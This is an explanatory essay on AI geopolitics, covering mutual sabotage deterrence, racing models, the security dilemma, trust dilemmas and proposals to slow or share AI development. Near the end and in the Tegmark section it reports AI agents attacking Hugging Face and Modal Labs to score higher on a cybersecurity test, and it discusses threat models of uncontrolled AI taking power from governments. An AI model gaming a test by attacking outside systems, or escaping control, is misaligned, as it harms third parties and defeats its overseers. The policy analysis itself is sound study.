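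During the Cold War, governments could count missile silos by satellite and detect underground nuclear tests with seismographs. A large data centre is also easy to find, because it draws a lot of power and gives off heat. But a photograph of its roof does not show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual objections to the analogy that it lists include AI's digital and hard-to-detect nature, its wide civilian use, and the role of private developers.

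The two threats also differ in what they would destroy. A nuclear exchange would kill many millions of people, while an attack on an AI project might ruin a training run or a building full of chips. Because carrying out the threat would be far less terrible under MAIM, a state might be more willing to do it, and its rival might fear it less.

AI might also advance faster than nuclear arsenals did. Neither superpower could suddenly gain a decisive nuclear advantage, because warheads and missiles take years to build. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence in months or years, and some of their critics think it might take days or weeks.

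Under MAD, each side kept enough weapons safe, many of them in submarines, to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so striking first was pointless. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first to stop its rival's project, because it may have no way to retaliate once the project succeeds. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He works at RAND, the American research institute where much of the early thinking about nuclear strategy took place.

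Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They see no reason to judge it by MAD's standards. Sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who did it, and MAIM only has to work for some years, until states have a form of deterrence they can verify. Still, because MAIM relies on pre-emption, hiding a data centre under a mountain would make it less stable, even though hiding missiles in submarines made the Cold War more stable.

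### When sabotage would pay: an illustration

A state's decision to attack would depend on how likely it thought its rival was to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's superintelligence would do a state 100 units of harm, and that the rival's project has a probability *p* of succeeding if nobody interferes. Sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping a project that would otherwise succeed. Whether or not it works, it also brings the state 15 units of harm from retaliation and other damage.

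If the state waits, its expected loss is 100*p*. If it sabotages the project, its expected loss is 15 + 40*p*, because sabotage cuts the project's chance to 40% of its original level. The two losses are equal when *p* is 25%, so sabotage benefits the state only when *p* is higher.

| Rival's true chance of success | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
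| 10% | 10 | 19 | Wait |
| 25% | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 40% | 40 | 31 | Sabotage |

But the state does not know the true chance. Suppose its intelligence agencies can be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction. If the true chance is 10% and they report 30%, the state attacks a project it should have left alone. If the true chance is 40% and they report 20%, it waits when it should have attacked. Either mistake makes it 9 units worse off.

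With errors of this size, the state can choose wrongly whenever the true chance is between 5% and 45%, and it can lose up to 12 units. If inspections reduced the error to 5 points, it could choose wrongly only between 20% and 30%, and it would lose at most 3 units. This is why the paper puts so much weight on transparency.

The example leaves out the rival's own fears. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes how each side might attack early because it expects the other to do so. If waiting exposes the state to a further expected loss of 6 units from an early attack by the rival, and sabotage would remove this danger, the threshold falls from 25% to 15%. The state then attacks projects that it would otherwise have tolerated.

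### Where the red line is

Deterrence needs a red line, an act that will trigger the threatened response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop superintelligence from being developed, agrees that states will not passively accept an unrestricted race. But according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the plan's main flaw is that it lacks a clear red line that outsiders can monitor.

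AI takes over research gradually, so a country can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. The acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026 had no obvious point at which a rival should have acted. A ban on making models better at AI research would draw the line earlier, but it would also block a lot of ordinary development, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools, so its abilities are hard to judge in advance.

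MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but until the rival accepts them, the state making the threat cannot tell whether the rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fleet of AI systems developing their successors without human involvement would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Governments could make the line clearer through talks, and mild sabotage would warn a rival that it had gone too far. As for the circularity, intelligence agencies already spy on each other's technology, so monitoring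 can begin before anyone agrees to inspections.

The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, but outsiders may not notice that people have stopped directing a company's research. Spies might find out, though a government would need to be very sure their reports were right before it attacked.

### Dispersed projects and fast progress

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that spies probably could not keep up with a rival's progress. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, and Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its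 American competitors. An agency that learns enough to judge a rival's progress may also learn enough to copy its work, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier development still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on AI-assisted inspections for a later period when development needs less compute or is less centralised. The commentary objects that the tools for such inspections do not exist yet. For now Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument, at least about finding the projects, but every improvement that lets developers do more with fewer chips weakens it.

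They face objections from both sides about the speed of AI progress. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. The authors reply that most projections give them months or years, and that inspections would let states enforce earlier red lines if necessary. Mazarr expects much slower progress. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that scientific discoveries will take years to become weapons or products. No single step would then give one country mastery over the rest, or the others a reason to go to war.

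Wildeford is another sceptic. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, he and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could carry the leader far ahead even if the initial gap were narrow. MAIM therefore requires progress to be fast enough to turn a few months' lead into dominance, but slow enough for a rival to notice and intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate falls within that range, but it is a projection about a process that nobody has yet studied in full.

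### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

Even a state that saw the danger in time might not be able to end it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one if something goes wrong. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. The MIRI author had not seen a game in which sabotage halted development, though he admits the sample is small. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

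The threat of sabotage is less believable when sabotage is less likely to work. If sabotage in the illustration worked 20% of the time instead of 60%, the state would gain from it only when the rival's chance of success was above 75%.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out a second problem. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. The threat would deter more if it included punishment beyond the loss of the project, such as attacks on other industries or the armed forces, but MIRI warns that this would carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

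Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. If the threats were tied to the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, it might choose safer ones. And if it went ahead despite several warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. They do not believe that any state would persist against such a response. These benefits are plausible, but slowing and steering a rival is a more modest aim than assuring that its project will fail.

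### Whether the threats would lead to war

The RAND researchers worry most that MAIM would start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Each government would scrutinize the other's AI projects with near paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. The researchers call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also consider the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

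Hendrycks and Khoja say that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that governments that fear a rival's superintelligence will be tempted to attack with or without a doctrine, and that an agreed escalation ladder would give them options short of war. They also think the critics misidentify the aggressor, because the state that seeks total dominance is acting coercively and a rival that sabotages its project is defending itself.

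This defence assumes that governments would attack each other's AI projects anyway. Mazarr sees little sign of that so far. American officials expect to stay ahead, and most Chinese experts seem to see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MIRI similarly asks why nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, if states have such strong reasons for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean. If so, it would be better to agree on rules before a crisis. But a public doctrine of sabotage could make both governments fear an attack that neither had planned, if Mazarr is right about their current views.

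Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends investing in intelligence, keeping American AI from falling far behind, and making society better able to withstand AI-enabled attacks. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry. Rival blocs would remain under these plans, but they would rely more on protecting themselves than on being vulnerable to each other. Mazarr recommends dispersing, hiding and hardening AI infrastructure, which under MAIM could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

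MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other states could monitor more easily. But countries would then give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### What the rivals would do together

MAIM requires a fair amount of contact between rivals. They would have to discuss the escalation ladder and red lines, and keep channels open so that one side could explain an incident before the other reacted. The September 2026 agreement on a channel for reporting AI incidents would help them do this. Rivals would also need to be somewhat open about their largest projects, for example by letting others confirm where their chips are or inspect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a route to such arrangements, because wary states will not accept limits unless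 they can detect cheating and stop it.

The rivals would also cooperate to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, who threaten all of them. Nuclear history offers some support for this. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux doubts that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable and what they would gain from restraint.

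Under MAIM, each bloc would build its own advanced AI models, compete to use them well, and keep the ability to disable the other's most dangerous projects. In their conclusion, however, Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a later project that is "multilaterally supervised" and whose benefits countries would share.

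## The case that a divided world is unstable

Amodei hopes that one bloc will win a lead, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expect rival blocs to hold each other back with threats. In both plans, separate groups of states build advanced AI and keep it from each other, perhaps for years. Critics object that such a world would be unstable and would end in war or loss of control no matter who was ahead, and that it would be a bad world to live in even if it lasted. They have worked out the first objection in far more detail.

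### A race that machines win

Max Tegmark made an early version of the first complaint in his reply to Amodei's 2024 essay. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the entente strategy a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race "both parties lose massively if either one crosses the finish line". His argument has four steps:

1. If Western countries hurry to build advanced AI, China will hurry too.
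2. Each side will then cut corners on safety in order to finish first.
3. Someone will therefore build advanced AI before anyone knows how to control it.
4. AI that nobody controls will take power from every government, including the one that built it.

If all four are right, it does not matter who leads. An 18-month lead is useful if developers can learn to control advanced AI in that time. If they need five years, the leader will use up its lead and then have to either go ahead without control or let its rival do so.

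The argument depends mostly on the third step. Tegmark argues that companies mostly train their models not to say harmful things, which is different from ensuring that the models don't have harmful goals. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first advanced AI to combine a language model with memory, programming tools and other software, and in 2024 he thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. Regulators want a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour, and he points out that no AI company can offer a comparable figure.

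Events since Tegmark's essay have given him some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this brings a reward. The attack suggests that control was still unsolved in 2026, but not that it will stay unsolved. Several commenters on the essay were more hopeful. One argued that researchers can try many methods and need only a few to succeed, and that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough without a mathematical proof. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that people could lose control of advanced AI, but they expect to avoid it.

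Tegmark proposes that countries develop what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. Each government would set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and companies would have to show that a product met them before releasing it. The standards would also cover the development of AI, and advanced AI would stay off the market until someone could give a numerical guarantee of its safety. The United States and China would adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, and later press other countries to follow.

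His critics find the definition too convenient. A program that predicts protein shapes is clearly controllable, but it is less clear whether a general assistant that can write software is. One critic complained that the proposal amounts to advice to build AI safely.

### When racing would make sense anyway

A commenter called Akash asked Tegmark whether he would support an entente if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted advanced AI as fast as possible and had much worse safety plans than the United States. Akash thought that the United States would then have to try to build it first or hope that China changed course. He added that the evidence in 2024 fell well short of this, and that many people had an incentive to exaggerate it.

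Tegmark did not name any such circumstances, and in effect denied that Akash's case would arise. He replied that neither government needs an agreement to hold back, because neither wants to lose power to a machine that one of its own companies has built. He said they had not yet acted on this because their leaders did not understand what was at stake. The reply is consistent with his argument, since if nobody can control advanced AI, building it first is pointless even against a reckless rival.

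Other commenters pointed out that a government less certain of disaster could reasonably race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, give a numerical example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than human extinction. The United States then goes ahead, because doing so carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for holding back.

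It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%, or if it became much less confident of its own control. Tegmark and the supporters of an entente disagree about both numbers, and about whether a victory for China would be as bad as extinction.

### The security dilemma

Tegmark's first step, that one side's hurry makes the other hurry, is an old idea in international relations. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). No world government protects states from each other, so each must protect itself, and much of what it does to protect itself makes others less safe. A country that buys tanks to defend its border also becomes better able to invade its neighbour. The neighbour cannot be sure what the tanks are for, or how a later government might use them, so it buys tanks too.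 Both countries have spent money without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a war.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell defensive from offensive preparations** | Most dangerous, because arming for safety looks like a threat and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but rivals can often be safe at the same time |
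| **States can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, though an aggressor still has an opportunity | Safest |

Advanced AI may belong in the most dangerous of these four positions. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, although this is unsettled. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about telling preparations apart, because they think a project to build superintelligence would look very different from ordinary commercial AI, so a country could limit such projects without giving up commercial AI.

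The dispute over chips already shows some of this pattern. The United States restricts chip exports to protect itself from Chinese military AI. China sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold it down and has restricted its mineral exports in response. The example is imperfect because the American controls are openly meant to weaken a rival, whereas in Jervis's dilemma a state harms others as a side effect of protecting itself.

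### Being overtaken

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into three. The United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races.

The United States has no guarantee of winning a race to superintelligence, and starting one may turn a cautious rival into a determined one. Rendall and colleagues do not think China was clearly racing when they wrote, but they expect it might feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold.

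Stolen research could also help the rival catch up. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked important information to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma. If foreign spies can get into an American project, China can keep pace with it. If they cannot, China may decide that its only remaining option is to attack the project. Extreme security measures might also drive away talented researchers, and they would probably concentrate the work in a few places that an enemy could hit.

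*Against Racing to AGI*, an earlier paper by two of Rendall's co-authors, questions whether a country would gain much by coming first. In its example, AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it is far less clear that it would dominate one at level 29. A country would then need a large lead to gain much, and such a lead is hard to achieve when a rival can steal its models or train its own on their answers.

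### Provoking a war

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state that feared a sudden defeat might let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions is a precedent.

Military strength would also become harder to judge, because governments cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as they count its missiles. If a rival has secretly broken into a country's military networks, the country may enter a confrontation without knowing how weak it is, and both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

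The last possibility is a preventive war, in which a state that expects to fall permanently behind attacks while it still can. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt this would happen. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a preventive attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan and its chip factories also raises the risk.

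Katzke and Futerman reach a stronger conclusion by granting the assumptions of those who support a race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. Under these assumptions, a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them. It might keep the project secret, but the project would be too large to hide. Or its rivals might believe that they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

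This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, who holds both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who wants a general technological advantage without expecting any single project to settle the balance of power. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can pursue such an advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their list also leaves out a rival that understands the danger but does not attack because it fears retaliation. That is a real possibility, given Mazarr's doubts about whether sabotage would work.

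### Losing control

The third danger is that AI escapes human control, which would threaten its builders and their enemies alike. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research, make countries more secretive, and prevent them from working on the problem together. The least careful developer might then decide the outcome for everyone, because a system that ten projects judge too dangerous to build still gets built if an eleventh disagrees.

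Katzke and Futerman add that the conditions that would make victory valuable would also make AI hard to control. If AI improved slowly, other countries would have time to catch up or intervene, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Such an advantage is likely only if AI improves very quickly around the level of superintelligence. In that case, control methods that worked a month earlier might fail on the newest system, and researchers would have almost no time to find new ones.

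Supporters of a race have an answer to part of this. Safety researchers need capable models to study, and such models can help with the research, so slower AI development would slow safety research as well. *Against Racing to AGI* takes this seriously but gives several reasons why speed would still do harm:

- If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have each generation of models for half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it.
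- Much safety research consists of tests that show when a model is becoming dangerous. The results are of little use to a developer that cannot afford to stop.
- Some protections are social. Parliaments need time to pass laws, rival governments need time to negotiate, and faster computers do little to speed this up.

The last of these reasons matters because misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, is only one of five catastrophes the paper considers. The others are deliberate misuse of AI that obeys its owner, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that add up to a collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems by people who each have good reasons to rely on them. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be 23%. Removing misalignment entirely would lower this only to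 19%.

However, the five are not fully independent, and the paper notes that some may become less likely as others become more likely. For example, AI that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over by itself but easier to misuse. Still, the list weakens the idea that a leader could use its lead to solve one technical problem and then be safe.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

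Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of Tegmark's second step, that rivals will cut corners on safety, in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In the model, each team has a capability *c*, representing its skill and resources. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and only the winner's AI matters.

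The third quantity is enmity, *e*, also between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds safely, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has a capability of 0.6, and each knows the other's capability. Their enmity is 0.5. A would like to take every precaution, but if it is too careful, B will overtake it. Because B starts 0.3 behind, it can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. Winning is therefore worth at most about *s* − 0.3 to B, where *s* is A's safety level, while letting A win is worth 0.5*s*. B is content to lose as long as 0.5*s* is at least *s* − 0.3, which holds when *s* is at most 0.6. A therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6 and wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

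More generally, if the leader is ahead by *d*, the highest safety level it can afford is *d*/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller.

| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |

The model therefore supports part of each side's argument. A larger lead makes the race safer, as Aschenbrenner says, and a lead as large as the enmity makes it completely safe. But hostility makes the race more dangerous, and a policy can increase both the lead and the hostility. Suppose export controls raise America's advantage from 0.3 to 0.4 but anger China, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5, making disaster more likely despite the larger lead.

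Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase with more teams and, more surprisingly, with more information. Suppose two teams are complete enemies and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, the average chance is 67%, because teams that are close know a small cut in safety could decide the race. Hendrycks wants rival states to be more open so that they can warn, inspect and restrain each other. The teams in the model can do none of those things, so this result may not apply to his proposal.

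The result depends on several other assumptions. If precautions did not slow a team down, it would have no reason to give them up. If a team that came second could still build a useful AI, as has happened with most technologies, losing would not be so bad. In the model, each team's capability is also fixed in advance, and nobody can steal research. The model shows how sensible teams that all fear a disaster could still cause one, but its percentages are not forecasts of a real race.

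### Whether both sides could hold back

Many supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. On this view, each country should race to develop AI whether or not its rival does.

*Against Racing to AGI* starts from that picture and changes the payoffs. The dangers of a race lower the value of both countries racing, doubts about a decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone, and the benefits of cooperation raise the value of both holding back. The result is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Katzke and Futerman describe the same situation with different payoffs.

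| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | *Against Racing to AGI* | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a trust dilemma, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With the payoffs in *Against Racing to AGI*, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 33% chance that its rival will do the same. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is 11%. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice however much a country trusts its rival to hold back. The exact thresholds mean little, because both papers use their payoffs only to illustrate an order of preference, but the difference between them shows how much the threshold depends on the payoffs chosen.

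The main disagreement is over whether racing alone is better than holding back together. A government could rank racing alone first if it was confident of controlling its AI and using it well, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma, but not if it expected a rival to attack or its own AI to escape. Even *Against Racing to AGI* takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

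### If the division lasted

Even Amodei fears that if rival blocs avoided all these disasters and coexisted for decades, the result could resemble *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power repressing its own people.

The military rivalry would never end, and each bloc would have to keep putting much of its best AI into weapons and intelligence gathering. *Against Racing to AGI* suggests that states in a lasting standoff would want AI that strongly favours their own side and works against everyone else. They would be training their most capable systems to seek power over a large part of humanity. Even a small risk of war, such as 1% each year, would add up to a 63% chance over a century, so a division that seemed stable to each generation might not be stable in the long run.

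Governments would also have reasons to watch people more closely. A bloc that depends on keeping technology from its rivals has to look for smugglers, spies and stolen models. The American rule of November 2026 already requires chip exporters to ask whom a foreign data centre serves. That is a modest demand, but AI that could read everyone's messages would make much wider searches easy, and governments could always use an enemy abroad as an excuse for them.

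Countries outside the blocs would have little say. Many need American permission to import advanced chips, and none can vote on the rules. If AI speeds up growth and medical research as much as Amodei expects, a country that gets it ten years late could fall too far behind to ever catch up. He would offer such a country the benefits on conditions, and a poor country might gladly accept. But it would then depend on a foreign government that could withdraw the benefits, and it might lose its trade with one bloc by joining the other.

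The best-developed part of this argument is about power inside each bloc. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI strong enough to dominate other countries would also be strong enough to dominate the country that built it. A company, a project leader or part of the security services could have a decisive advantage over every other American, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman would want such an AI to refuse illegal orders, as a good soldier does. Working out how to build one would require public debate about law and ethics as well as engineering, and a race makes that debate difficult because developers have to work fast and in secret. In a lasting rivalry, a government might never feel safe enough to end the secrecy.

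These worries are serious, but not all of them are specific to a divided world. Sharing control of AI could also require a lot of surveillance. One of Tegmark's commenters expected that, as computers improved, a worldwide ban on the most dangerous AI would eventually require confiscating powerful home computers, blocking encrypted traffic and inspecting every government's secret facilities. A single authority over AI would also concentrate power, and its victims would have no rival state to flee to. The Cold War is a mixed precedent. Western Europe became rich and remained largely free during four decades of division, but wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people. Whether a lasting division would be dismal therefore depends on conditions inside the blocs and how they treat everyone else. Those who claim it would be dismal have so far offered plausible reasoning but little evidence.

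### Fearon, Kreps and the reply from a large lead

Other writers think critics exaggerate the instability. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would make a successful nuclear first strike possible. Such a strike would require finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defence that let nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI can still deter an attack, so it has less reason to start a war while it can.

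If nuclear deterrence survives, a divided world looks more stable, but the main argument for dividing it is weaker, because a lead in AI does not bring the military superiority on which the entente's bargain depends. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Countermeasures against a foreign attack would also do nothing to stop a country from losing control of its own AI.

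"Racing toward clarity", an essay by Sarah Kreps, another American political scientist, argues that accelerating the development of advanced AI could strengthen strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her among the writers who hope that AI will be less prone than people to the biases and emotions that lead to wars by mistake. Speed could also help by shortening the period when each side has to guess what AI will be able to do and who will have it first, which may be the most dangerous time.

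Clear information could still lead to war, however, because a state that learned its rival was about to win might launch a preventive attack. Faster development would also leave less time for safety research, so even if Kreps is right about war, loss of control over AI could become more likely.

The entente's supporters would instead answer that a race is dangerous only when it is close. If the United States were several years ahead, it could take its time, and China would have little hope of catching up by being reckless. The Armstrong model gives this argument limited support. Amodei's later call for companies in democracies to slow down together also answers part of Tegmark's objection, since a coalition that did so would not cut corners in the way Tegmark's second step predicts.

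Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could get that far ahead peacefully. They think Aschenbrenner assumes that it could reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with acceptable losses. He also assumes that the United States would use its position to insist on safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. The model leaves out the risk of provoking a war because its teams cannot attack each other. In a real race, the leader would face the greatest danger of attack while its lead was growing but still too small to protect it.

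## The case for joint control and shared benefits

Governments that fear a race still need a reason to share AI, or control of it, with rivals they distrust. Eric Drexler, an American engineer who pioneered the study of nanotechnology, thinks AI could give them one by making everyone much richer. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that when technology multiplies what the world can produce, cooperation becomes a safer way to get rich than fighting over shares. "Paretotopian" comes from "Pareto improvement", the economic term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and describes a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

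### Half of a much larger total

Suppose two blocs each own half of the world's resources. In a later article with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of 1,000, and a half share of the total with a 90% share. He assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of a bloc's resources worth as much to it as the last, so we can measure each bloc's gain in doublings of its current resources.

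| Gain to one bloc, in doublings | Total grows by 50% | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| It takes half | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| It takes 90% | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| Extra gain from taking 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Half of the vast expansion is worth about seven times as much to a bloc as 90% of the modest one. Even a greedy bloc should therefore avoid a fight over shares if the fight would prevent the vast expansion.

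The last row is a problem for Drexler's argument, because taking 90% adds the same 0.8 doublings however large the total is. He concedes this in a footnote and answers that people do not value wealth this way. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a lot about getting $200,000, but much less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million.

The risk of conflict gives him a better answer. Suppose a bloc that tries to take 90% might start a war that would leave it with a tenth of what it has now, a loss of 3.3 doublings. If the total is going to grow by 50%, the attempt makes sense as long as the chance of war is below 18%. If the total is going to grow 1,000-fold, the chance must be below 6%. At a risk of 10%, the bloc would try to take 90% in the first case but share in the second, where it has far more to lose.

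This works only if governments see the whole expansion coming and treat it as one decision. Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions is different. If AI makes the world 50% richer every few years, governments will face the modest case repeatedly, and each time a grab may look worth the risk.

The argument also fails for a government that mainly wants to be ahead. A government with 90% of the total has nine times as much as its rival, however large the total is, so growth doesn't reduce the temptation. Drexler hopes that great wealth will make people care less about rank, but he grants that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Rivals may also disagree about what the resources are for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the economics of trade to such disputes. Its example is a dispute between deep ecologists, who want to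 leave wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. Each side can do better by compromising than by fighting for sole control.

Fear is harder to deal with than greed, because a government that would be content with half may still try to take more if it worries about what its rival will do with the other half. Drexler believes that a state can be secure next to a much richer one, but he puts off explaining why. Plans for joint control are mostly meant to provide that security by agreement.

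### Preparing to slow down

The mildest of these plans let each country keep control of its own AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case this becomes necessary. They warned that AI research might soon be largely automated and outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

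A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and attacked both to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of rapid AI development, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

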